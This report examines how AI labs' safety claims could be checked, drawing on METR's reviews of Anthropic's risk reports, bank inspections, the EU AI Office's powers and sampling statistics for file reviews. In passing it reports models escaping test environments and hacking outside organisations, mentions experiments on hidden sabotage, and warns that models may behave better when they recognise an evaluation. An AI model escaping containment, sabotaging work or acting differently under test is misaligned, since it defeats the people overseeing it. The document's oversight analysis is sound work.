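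The second piece of evidence, months of public use, can reassure a reviewer in April, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model. A checker should take this timing into account, because it means the review supports Anthropic's conclusion more than the way Anthropic reached it.

### What METR could and could not check

The review took a little over seven weeks. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document with the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for faster AI research. The two sides discussed the material in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished reviews on 27 April.

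In the sabotage review, METR privately asked Anthropic to clarify more than two dozen points, and some of the answers led it to drop or downgrade objections. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives that might teach a model to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them, and that people had then checked whether those looked any worse than the rest. Another answer revealed flaws in an experiment on hidden sabotage. The flaws probably made the model look more capable than it was, which was mildly reassuring, but finding them raised mild concern about the other experiments.

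However, METR did not speak to the five employees. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it "only received summaries of the follow-ups". Under the rule from Wirecard, METR would have needed to read the original messages, with names removed, or interview the five without a manager present.

Anthropic could also veto publication of the whole review. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review never appeared. But a reviewer who knows the firm can block a report has a reason to soften it, and readers cannot tell whether that happened.

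The scope was also narrow. By the time METR published, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the report's argument nor the review applied to it. This will keep happening if reviews take two months and firms release new models more often than that. At the end of each deep dive, a supervisor could ask the firm which conclusions it still relies on for its newest model.

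### The reviews of the August 2026 report

METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight because they used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic again held a veto and made no redactions.

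The other review covered automated research, and METR combined it with an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. The team interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

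| Subject of the review | Period in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March | Unredacted report; answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto; METR reworded one point |
| Automated research, February report | 6 March to 27 April | Non-public supplement; summaries of the follow-ups | Veto; no redactions |
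| Misalignment, August report | Published 20 October | Internal version of the report | Veto; no redactions |
| Automated research, August report, and the speed-up at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | Private report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Right to redact; Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The deeper investigation again found a public statement that was firmer than the private evidence. In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference matters because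 a doubling can help trigger an external review under Anthropic's policy.

METR itself estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the benchmark estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic's February argument had left out the possibility of a large speed-up without full automation, and within half a year that possibility had become the main subject.

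METR had much better access than in the spring. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training metrics, computing power by type of work, scores for unreleased models and internal forecasts. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and according to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

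More access also brought more redaction. METR negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It used that right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence was withheld, but they still have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says the team has six people and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The lack of a veto removes the worst feature of the earlier terms.

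OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

All of this depends on the companies' consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke, and that it has too few staff and too many social ties to the labs. The point about authority is hard to answer, since a bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss a skilled person it dislikes. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is a more basic difficulty, which is that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly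 verify. METR's reviews partly support this, since much of the work went into establishing what a sentence meant and what it was based on.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about METR's investigation and asked for the report without redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, explained that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

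Under section 166 this problem would hardly arise, because the regulator reads the whole report in confidence and the firm's competitors never see it. Later that day, Byrne (2026) asked for much the same arrangement in a reply to Anthropic's letter. Byrne argued that even a good reason for withholding material from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and gave Anthropic until 11 December to send a copy.

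## On-site inspections

METR's first reviews of Anthropic relied mostly on documents and answers the company had prepared. Examiners on site can also notice things nobody wrote down.

### The four phases of an inspection

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In 2021 and 2022 it inspected 22 of them to check how well they managed their loans on commercial property, such as offices and shops. Remote work and online shopping had made these loans riskier. *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk* (Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis) describes the four phases of an inspection, which together usually take up to three months. The ECB's guide to inspections dates from 2018, and a revised version is expected by the end of 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB updating supervisory guidance* (2026).

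In the preparation phase, the ECB formally notifies the bank, asks for information and holds a kick-off meeting, where the head of the inspection explains its purpose and scope. The inspectors work separately from the supervisors who deal with the bank all year, so they have less reason to protect a good working relationship. Some banks start fixing weaknesses straight after the kick-off meeting, which is good for their safety but can hide how they were working beforehand. Inspectors who want to know that should secure the relevant logs before the meeting.

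Suppose a bank says that it revalues every office building securing its loans once a year. Its written policy requires this, and its latest report shows no overdue valuations. An inspector who sits beside the clerk handling valuations and follows one building through the whole process may find that, when the appraiser's report is late, the clerk copies last year's figure into the system so that the loan does not show up as overdue.

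The inspector can then query the loan database herself for every building whose recorded value has not changed for two years, so that she doesn't depend on the bank's definition of an overdue valuation. If she asked the bank for a list, it would probably run its usual report, which counts a copied figure as a new valuation.

Junior staff often know how a rule works in practice. A lender's head of valuations may sincerely describe the appraisers as independent, while a clerk, interviewed alone, says that the department asks for a second opinion whenever a value is too low to support the loan. The inspector should ask both of them and the internal auditor the same question, then look for records that show which account is right, such as invoices for second opinions. She would also sample loan files to see how common the problem is.

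The ECB's inspectors found problems with valuations. Recorded values often differed from market values, valuation reports were out of date, and banks did too little to rotate and oversee their appraisers. Several banks had no consistent standards for granting property loans. Because every inspection team followed the same work programme, the ECB could compare results across banks.

In the reporting phase, the inspectors complete their report and hold a closing meeting with the bank. The ECB then sends the chief executive a follow-up letter listing the actions it requires or recommends, with any deadlines. The 22 banks received 297 of these measures, an average of 13.5 each.

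### Inspections and desk reviews at euro-area banks

Supervisors examined the same subject at fifteen other banks from their desks, in a targeted review, the ECB's version of a thematic review. Jo and colleagues used another 44 large banks, which had neither an inspection nor a review, as a comparison group.

They measured the effect with the coverage ratio, which is the money a bank has set aside for losses on bad loans divided by the value of those loans. A bank with €100 million of bad property loans and €60 million set aside has a coverage ratio of 60 per cent. A bank that is slow to admit its losses will usually have a low ratio and be less able to absorb the losses when they come.

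The researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at uninspected banks from the change at banks the ECB inspected. The property market was falling at the time, so simply comparing inspected banks before and after the visit would have been misleading. To take invented figures, suppose the ratio fell from 62 to 60 per cent at inspected banks and from 62 to 48 per cent at the others. The inspected banks lost 2 points and the others lost 14, so the estimate would be that inspections kept the ratio 12 points higher than it would otherwise have been. This is right only if the two groups' ratios would have moved in parallel without the inspections. They did move broadly in parallel until the end of 2022.

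After all the researchers' adjustments for differences between banks, the average effect of an inspection was about 12 points. The average for a desk review was 3.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two effects diverged in the quarterly estimates.

| Quarters after the start | Effect of an inspection (percentage points) | Effect of a desk review (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
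| 0 | +9.0 | +1.1 |
| 2 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| 4 | +14.3 | +1.7 |
| 6 | +19.7 | −3.2 |
| 8 | +16.9 | −2.4 |

After six months, the desk reviews had raised coverage almost as much as the inspections. The effect of the desk reviews then faded, while coverage at the inspected banks stayed higher for at least eight quarters. From the tenth quarter, the estimates for inspections also shrink and are no longer clearly different from zero. A supervisor who wants a lasting change may therefore have to repeat inspections every two or three years.

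The researchers measure the effect of an inspection from the day the inspectors arrive, but that of a desk review only from the quarter when the ECB sent its feedback, about a year after the exercise began. Any improvement that banks made during the desk review would therefore not count towards its measured effect.

Jo and colleagues call their results "robust conditional associations rather than definitive causal effects", mainly because the ECB chose banks for inspection based on risk, not at random. The groups are also small. Part of the effect is mechanical. If inspectors order a bank to set aside more money and it does, its coverage ratio rises even if its attitude to risk stays the same. The study cannot separate this from a real change of attitude.

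It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from being on site. The inspected banks received 13.5 measures each, and the ECB rated 60 per cent of these as high or very high in severity. The banks in the desk review received about five each, and 28 per cent were that severe. Inspectors may have found more because they were there, or binding demands may have worked just as well after a desk review. The 9-point increase in the first quarter mostly came before any letter, which suggests that the visit itself matters. Still, a supervisor that can visit AI labs but cannot order them to do anything should not expect the inspection results in the table.

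### Italy and Portugal

Stronger causal evidence comes from Italy, where the central bank inspects small mutual banks without warning. Each year it lists eligible banks, and an unpublished algorithm selects some of them independently of their financial health. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) compared the selected banks with eligible banks that the algorithm did not select.

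Italian banks must report on their loans to the central bank every month, so the inspections check what the banks themselves have reported. In the first quarter after an inspection, a bank's stock of loans classified as bad rose by about 3.6 per cent and its provisions rose by 3.8 per cent. Since an inspection does not itself make loans go bad, the most likely explanation is that the banks had been putting off classifying them as bad, often by lending more to a struggling company so that it could keep up its payments.

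Total lending by inspected banks fell by about 2.3 per cent and took seven quarters to recover, but only failing companies had their credit cut. Healthy companies got more credit, invested more and hired more. Credit to failing companies dropped by about 66 per cent compared with what uninspected banks lent them. This figure should be interpreted with some care because the researchers called a company "failing" if an inspected bank had reclassified its loan around the time of the visit, and a bank would be expected to lend less to such a company. They also checked the results using other definitions.

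Besides changing the banks' loan books, the inspections made board members more likely to leave and led banks to hire more staff for their internal control units. This makes it less likely that the banks only made their reported figures look better. The main limitation is that these were small local banks, and a large company with a big legal department might respond differently.

Portugal's banking supervisor carried out a special inspection of the loans of the country's eight largest banks. *On-site inspecting zombie lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2023) found that a bank became up to 20 per cent less likely to refinance failing companies after an inspection, but only in the sectors that the inspectors had examined. If AI labs behave in the same way, inspecting their biological safeguards would do little to improve the security of their model weights, and a supervisor would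 have to inspect each separately.

### Behaviour under observation

People work differently when an inspector is watching. American hospitals receive unannounced visits from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them. Barnett, Olenski and Jena compared elderly patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during such visits between 2008 and 2012 with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Among patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the others. The difference was larger in large teaching hospitals, at 5.93 against 6.41 per cent. The researchers could not tell what staff had done differently, but care seems to have been slightly better for a week and then returned to normal.

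A firm that knows when inspectors are coming can falsify records as well as temporarily improve its practices. For many years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspected American drug factories without warning but gave foreign factories weeks to prepare. The journalist Katherine Eban describes in *Bottle of Lies* a January 2014 visit to a factory in Toansa, India. The factory expected inspectors on a Monday, but they came on the Sunday and found staff backdating documents.

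The FDA then tried inspections in India with little or no notice. Eban reports that the share of inspections ending in the agency's most serious grade rose by almost 60 per cent. The agency did not run this as a controlled experiment, so part of the rise may be due to more experienced or more suspicious inspectors. It ended the trial in 2015 and announced in 2025 that it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

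A surprise inspection using the standard American emissions test would not have caught Volkswagen's cheating, whichever of its diesel cars the inspector chose. Hidden software used the car's speed, steering wheel position and other signals to detect the laboratory test, in which the wheels turn but nobody steers. It then switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

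Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One model exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars in December 2014, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its new models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

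So a checker needs to vary the test as well as the date, especially when testing AI. Using ordinary customer accounts can help hide a test from the lab, but the model may still behave better when a question looks like part of an evaluation, even if nobody at the lab intended that. A supervisor can reduce this risk by sending requests that resemble those of real customers and comparing the results with records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

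### Examiners who stay

Some supervisors station examiners permanently inside a firm. These examiners learn who really makes the decisions, and they can attend meetings without giving notice. Staff can't change their behavior for an examiner all year, so the examiners see how the firm operates normally as well as during inspections.

Inspectors who work on site can still overlook the part of a company where the problem is. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by one unit in London. *The New York Times* reported that about 110 examiners from two American agencies worked inside the bank at the time, but none worked in that unit.

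Examiners can also grow close to the people they watch. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, and a culture in which staff were afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra, one of the specialists the New York Fed hired afterwards, worked inside Goldman Sachs and concluded that it had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months but denied that her findings were the reason. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, in which some colleagues sounded very reluctant to press Goldman. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether Goldman's policy was adequate.

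Supervisors usually rotate inspectors to keep them from growing too close to the firms they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and it limits how many years they may spend at one plant. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting some American banks, and Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that federal examiners gave the same banks worse ratings than state examiners did. A supervisor of AI labs could likewise send in a second team every year or two and investigate any sudden change in the ratings.

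The ECB's separation of roles is another safeguard. Resident staff could tell a visiting team where to look, and the visiting team, which does not work alongside the firm's employees every day, would write the findings.

### What an inspector could see at an AI lab

A lot of a lab's work happens on computers in distant data centres, so inspectors with the right login could see much of it remotely. They would still want to be in the office for interviews and the meetings where people decide whether a model is ready.

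| The lab's claim | What the documents would show | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few named people can copy the model weights | An access policy and a list of names | Ask an engineer who is not on the list to try, then see whether anyone notices |
| Models under test cannot reach the internet | A diagram of the network | Run a harmless program in the test environment that tries to contact an outside server |
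| Staff respond to monitoring alerts at any hour | A rota and monthly totals | Set off a test alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time the response |
| Testers can delay a release | A written procedure and the minutes of past meetings | Attend a release meeting, then ask the testers in private what happened the last time they objected |

The inspector should agree on the first three tests with one senior person, who can stop them if something goes wrong and promises not to tell anyone else. The second test is the most urgent because several of Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

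The release meeting is the hardest to judge, because executives who know an inspector is in the room may ask more careful questions than usual. The private interviews and messages from earlier releases help with this. If the testers say that nobody has ever delayed a launch, and the messages show that they asked for more time three times, the inspector has learned more than she could from the meeting.

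Inspections are slow compared with the pace of AI releases. The ECB has had a similar problem with the mathematical models banks use to calculate their risks. Banks needed its approval for any material change to a model, which could mean a long on-site investigation and running the old and new models side by side. Under rules that took effect on 1 October, fewer changes lead to an on-site review, according to Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks' capital risk model changes*. A supervisor of AI labs could save time by inspecting the controls that stay in place from one model to the next, such as those on access to the weights, and returning early only when the lab changes them.

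Some labs have offered to let outside evaluators in. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give an outside team desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures. The team could publish its main findings about risks, incidents and practices, and say what access Anthropic had refused. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the plan within hours. Ough also recalls that OpenAI dissolved its "Superalignment" safety unit within a year of announcing it, but suggests that the new promise may last longer because it could discourage legislation. If so, the labs may lose interest once the threat of legislation passes.

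### The EU AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has not needed AI companies' consent to examine their most capable models. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give it three powers over providers of general-purpose models.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act requires a company to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission has long used similar wording in competition cases. The law firm Orrick's guide to the new powers, *The EU AI Act*, says that such requests can cover hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts, which the Commission believes can reveal a company's "true intentions". A rejected draft of a lab's safety framework could show which promises the lab decided not to make.

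Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when documents are not enough to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Before requesting access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

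Under Article 93, the Office can afterwards require a company to comply, to reduce a serious risk or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw a model from the market (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). It can also make a company's own commitments legally binding. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

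None of the three articles lets officials enter a company's premises or interview its staff. Orrick points out that two other recent EU laws, on digital markets and digital services, do give the Commission these powers. However, when the same company makes both a model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Office can act as a market surveillance authority for the product, and those authorities may inspect sites. Orrick wrote before the EU amended the Act in 2026, and Christoph expected the amendments to widen the Office's responsibility for such products. Such an inspection would have to concern the product, so it might not cover a model that the lab uses only internally.

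Most of the leading labs have their main offices in California, where EU officials cannot enter a building unless the company agrees or American authorities help them.

The Office can still do much of an inspector's work remotely. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to include the model weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Officials may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. The company must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder their work.

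The Commission may also order a company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This deals with part of the Volkswagen problem, because a company cannot easily train its model to pass tests it cannot see, but the model may still recognise a test.

With this access, the Office could probably run its own queries on a company's systems. The Act requires companies to protect their riskiest models and the infrastructure around them, so the Office could argue that an evaluation should cover who can copy the weights. It would have a weaker case for reading executives' messages about a release, although it could request them under Article 91. It cannot compel a junior tester to answer questions.

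So far the Office has mainly asked for information. The first test of its powers came when AI agents hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

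The answers will be self-reports too. Three civil society groups make the same point about the Act as a whole in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They say its most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, so they want the EU to build up the capacity to check claims such as those about computing power and test results.

The Office does not have the staff for that. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU should have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Recruitment is difficult, partly because candidates must have European citizenship and be willing to live in Brussels. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes a researcher who calls the pool of European AI talent "very small". If the Office put five people in each of five labs, it would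 need 25 specialists, plus staff to read their reports.

### Hungary's proposal to put teams inside the labs

Hungary wants the EU to do this anyway. In October 2026 its government published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. The team would join a lab's work while the lab was still developing and testing a model. It would assess the risks and could step in if necessary, even to slow or stop development of a model it considered dangerous.

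Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, argued for the plan on his way into a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. He said that Amodei had made similar proposals, but that voluntary promises by companies are not enough and governments have to take over the initiative (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). The main difference between the two schemes is that Anthropic chose its evaluators and could ask them to leave, while a lab could not dismiss an EU team that was there by law.

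The plan would fill the biggest gap in the Office's powers, because its staff would see a model before release and could talk to the people building it. It would need new legislation, since Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for resident teams, and the cooperation of American companies or the American government. The EU could perhaps make resident teams a condition of selling the most capable models in Europe, but a company might then launch there late or not at all.

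Another difficulty, which Martino Lena raises, is that a team inside a lab would still judge the lab by definitions the lab had largely written. A team that stayed for years might even come to see those definitions as obvious.

Giving resident experts the power to stop a model could also create a conflict of interest if they help develop it. An expert who advised on a safeguard might be slow to admit later that it had failed, because she would be judging her own advice. The EU could avoid this by having the resident experts observe and report, and leaving the decision to stop a model to officials in Brussels who had no part in building it.

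## Sample-based file reviews

A team inside a lab can watch staff make only a few decisions, so it has to read records to find out how the company handled hundreds of others. METR did this for one survey claim by tracing it back to individual answers. In a file review, the reviewer does the same with a sample of records. If the sample is random, as few as 59 files can show whether a fault is common among 50,000.

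### The procedure

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) sets out how examiners should draw and judge a sample.

The examiner first defines the population. If a bank claims to vet every customer before opening an account, the population might be all accounts the bank opened in 2026, and the result will apply only to that year. In one of the OCC's examples, examiners leave out the claims that a bank's internal auditors have already tested, so their conclusion covers only the remaining claims.

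Before drawing a sample, the examiner should test whether the list is complete, for instance by comparing the number of accounts on it with the number in the bank's ledger. She then chooses a tolerance rate (the rate of exceptions she wants to rule out) and a confidence level. The OCC forbids examiners to change either after selecting the files. Otherwise, an examiner who found an exception could loosen the standard until the bank passed.

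To draw the sample, the examiner numbers the files and selects them with a random number generator. The OCC tells examiners who use Excel to save the numbers as a PDF immediately, because the spreadsheet generates new ones whenever somebody opens it. The examiner should also check for repeated numbers. In the OCC's example of 64 random numbers, 898 and 1,819 each appear twice, so an examiner who used that list would review only 62 loans.

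The examiner then checks each file against a written test with a yes-or-no answer. For the bank, the test might be whether the file contains a copy of an identity document and a note on the source of the money, both dated no later than the day the account opened. A file that nobody can find should count as an exception, because if the examiner replaced it with another, the bank could keep its worst files out of the review by losing them.

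Examiners grade exceptions by seriousness. A document dated one day late is less serious than a missing one. The OCC also wants examiners to look for a common cause, since several small exceptions can reveal a weak control. How examiners count exceptions depends on what the conclusion is about. If it is about the share of faulty loans, a loan that breaks two rules counts as one exception.

Finally, she decides whether the result is enough or whether she needs to read more files.

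### The chance of catching a faulty file

Suppose a share *p* of the files is faulty. A single random draw picks a sound file with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the population is large, the chance that *n* draws all pick sound files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one faulty file is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of files are faulty and the examiner reads ten, she has a 40 per cent chance of catching one. To find how many files she needs for a confidence level *C*, she sets the formula equal to *C* and solves for *n*:

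*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95 per cent confidence and a 5 per cent fault rate, the formula gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so she must read 59 files. For a 1 per cent fault rate, it gives 298.1, so she must read 299. The OCC gives the same two numbers in its table of sample sizes.

A sample of 59 works as well for two million accounts as for 20,000, because the chance of picking a faulty file depends on the share of files that are faulty, not on the total number. Rarer faults take much longer to find. At half an hour per file, 59 files take about four working days and 299 take about four weeks. An examiner who reads 59 files when only 1 per cent are faulty has a 45 per cent chance of finding a faulty one.

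### What zero exceptions prove, and what one changes

A clean sample makes a high fault rate implausible, but does not prove that every file is sound. If 5 per cent or more of the bank's files were faulty, a random sample of 59 would come out clean less than one time in twenty. So the examiner can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the fault rate is below about 5 per cent.

She can approximate this upper bound as 3/*n*. The bound is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The upper bound is about 3 per cent after 100 clean files and about 0.3 per cent after 1,000.

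One exception disproves a claim about "every" customer. It also raises the upper bound, as the OCC's figures for 95 per cent confidence show.

| Exceptions found | Upper bound after reading 59 files | Upper bound after reading 299 files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 7.79% | 1.58% |
| 2 | 10.29% | 2.09% |
| 3 | 12.62% | 2.57% |

If the examiner finds one exception in 59 files, the sample rate is 1.7 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as 7.79 per cent, so she can no longer rule out a breach of the 5 per cent limit. With three exceptions, her best guess is that about one file in twenty is faulty, but it could be as many as one in eight.

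### Whether to extend

An examiner who finds one exception in 59 files cannot simply read another 34 and pass the bank if those are clean. She would have needed 93 files to show that the rate is below 5 per cent if she had planned from the start to allow one exception, but adding files after finding an exception gives the bank a second chance to pass. Suppose 5 per cent of the files are faulty. The chance that the first 59 are clean, and the bank passes, is 4.8 per cent. The chance that they contain one exception and the next 34 are clean adds 2.6 per cent. The total chance of wrongly clearing the bank is then about 7.5 per cent instead of 5.

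Fresh samples cause a bigger problem if the firm can keep asking for them. If 5 per cent of a bank's files were faulty and it got ten separate samples of 59, it would have a 39 per cent chance of getting at least one sample with no faulty files, which it could show to its board.

The OCC therefore requires a new draw when examiners want to test more files, and sends them to its economists if they want to base an estimate on the new sample. Examiners can also draw the new sample from a narrower population. In one example, a bank makes loans through three channels, and examiners draw 18 loans from the first, eight from the second and five from the third. They find two exceptions, both in the third channel. Five loans are too few to calculate an exception rate for that channel, but the two exceptions are a good reason to draw a new sample from it alone.

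Sometimes it makes more sense to stop a review early. If four of the first ten files are faulty, the examiner can pause and ask the bank to check her facts and look for the cause. If the bank confirms that its practice is deficient, she can end the review and leave the bank to work out how many other files are affected. She must not then use the ten files to estimate the fault rate, because the faults in them led her to stop.

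### Random and judgemental samples

The OCC calls a risk-based selection a judgemental sample. In one of its examples, a bank may be treating 100 business loans as healthier than they are.

| Type of loan | Number of loans | Loans read | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90 days late, no warning grade | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| "Substandard" | 46 | 10 | 0 |
| "Doubtful" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Warning grade and over 90 days late | 2 | 2 | 2 |

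The examiners read 24 of the 100 loans and found five exceptions, or 21 per cent. That rate can't be applied to all 100 loans, because four of the five exceptions came from two tiny groups that the examiners read in full. They may therefore report only the number of loans they read and the number of exceptions they found.

The formula for catching a faulty file works only if every draw has the same chance *p* of picking one. A random draw guarantees this. When an examiner chooses the files, the chance depends on how well she guesses which ones are faulty, and nobody knows that. If she guesses badly, a clean sample of 59 may be no evidence about the files she passed over. A sample she picks herself is judgemental, even if she took the number 59 from the table.

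### Small populations and the nuclear formula

A reviewer needs fewer files when the population is small. Suppose a lab has granted 200 people access to its model weights, and four of the grants lack proper approval. With *p* at 2 per cent, the formula for large populations gives a sample of 149 files. The reviewer needs only 105, because each sound file she removes makes the next one more likely to be faulty.

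To check this, imagine that she has drawn 105 files and left 95 unread. The chance that the first faulty grant is among the unread files is 95/200. If it is, 94 unread places remain among 199 files, so the chance for the second is 94/199, and so on:

95/200 × 94/199 × 93/198 × 92/197 = 4.9%

She therefore has a 95.1 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 104 files, the chance would be 94.9 per cent, just short of the target.

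Nuclear inspectors use a version of this calculation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The operator of a plant declares how many containers it has and how much material each one holds, and inspectors measure a random sample. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) gives the number of containers to measure as:

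*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up

*N* is the number of containers, *D* is the number with material missing, and β is the chance inspectors are willing to accept of missing the diversion. With 200 containers, four of them with material missing, and β at 5 per cent, the formula gives a sample size of 106. The exact answer is 105. Krieger and Burr describe the formula as an approximation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

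The method is useful elsewhere because of how inspectors choose *D*. They start with the amount of material that would matter, called a significant quantity, and work out the smallest number of containers an operator would have to tamper with to get it. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with invented but realistic figures for an enrichment plant. The plant has 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing 60 kilograms of uranium-235, and a significant quantity is 75 kilograms, so the operator would have to take material from at least two cylinders. Inspectors would need to measure 389 of the 500 to have a 95 per cent chance of measuring at least one of those two.

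A supervisor of AI labs can likewise ask how few faulty records of each kind it would take to cause serious harm. One improper access grant could be enough for somebody to steal the model weights, so *D* would be 1. With 200 grants, the formula gives a sample size of 190, so the supervisor may as well read all 200.

### Faults that the reader does not recognise

The figures so far assume that the reviewer recognises every faulty file she reads. Bevill and colleagues separate the probability of drawing a faulty item from the probability of recognising it. If 5 per cent of files are faulty and the reviewer recognises only half of the faulty files she reads, a sample of 59 gives her a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one, instead of 95 per cent. She would need to read 119 files to restore the 95 per cent chance.

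An operator can make missing material harder to recognise by taking a little from each of many cylinders. Inspectors would probably select one of those cylinders, but a crude instrument would not detect the small difference. In the enrichment example, inspectors therefore measure 25 enriched cylinders with an instrument whose typical error is 15 per cent, 12 with one whose error is 2 per cent, and seven with one whose error is 0.1 per cent. A file reviewer can also mix methods. She might check the dates on 59 test reports, compare the scores with the model's raw answers in 20, and have an engineer rerun five of the tests.

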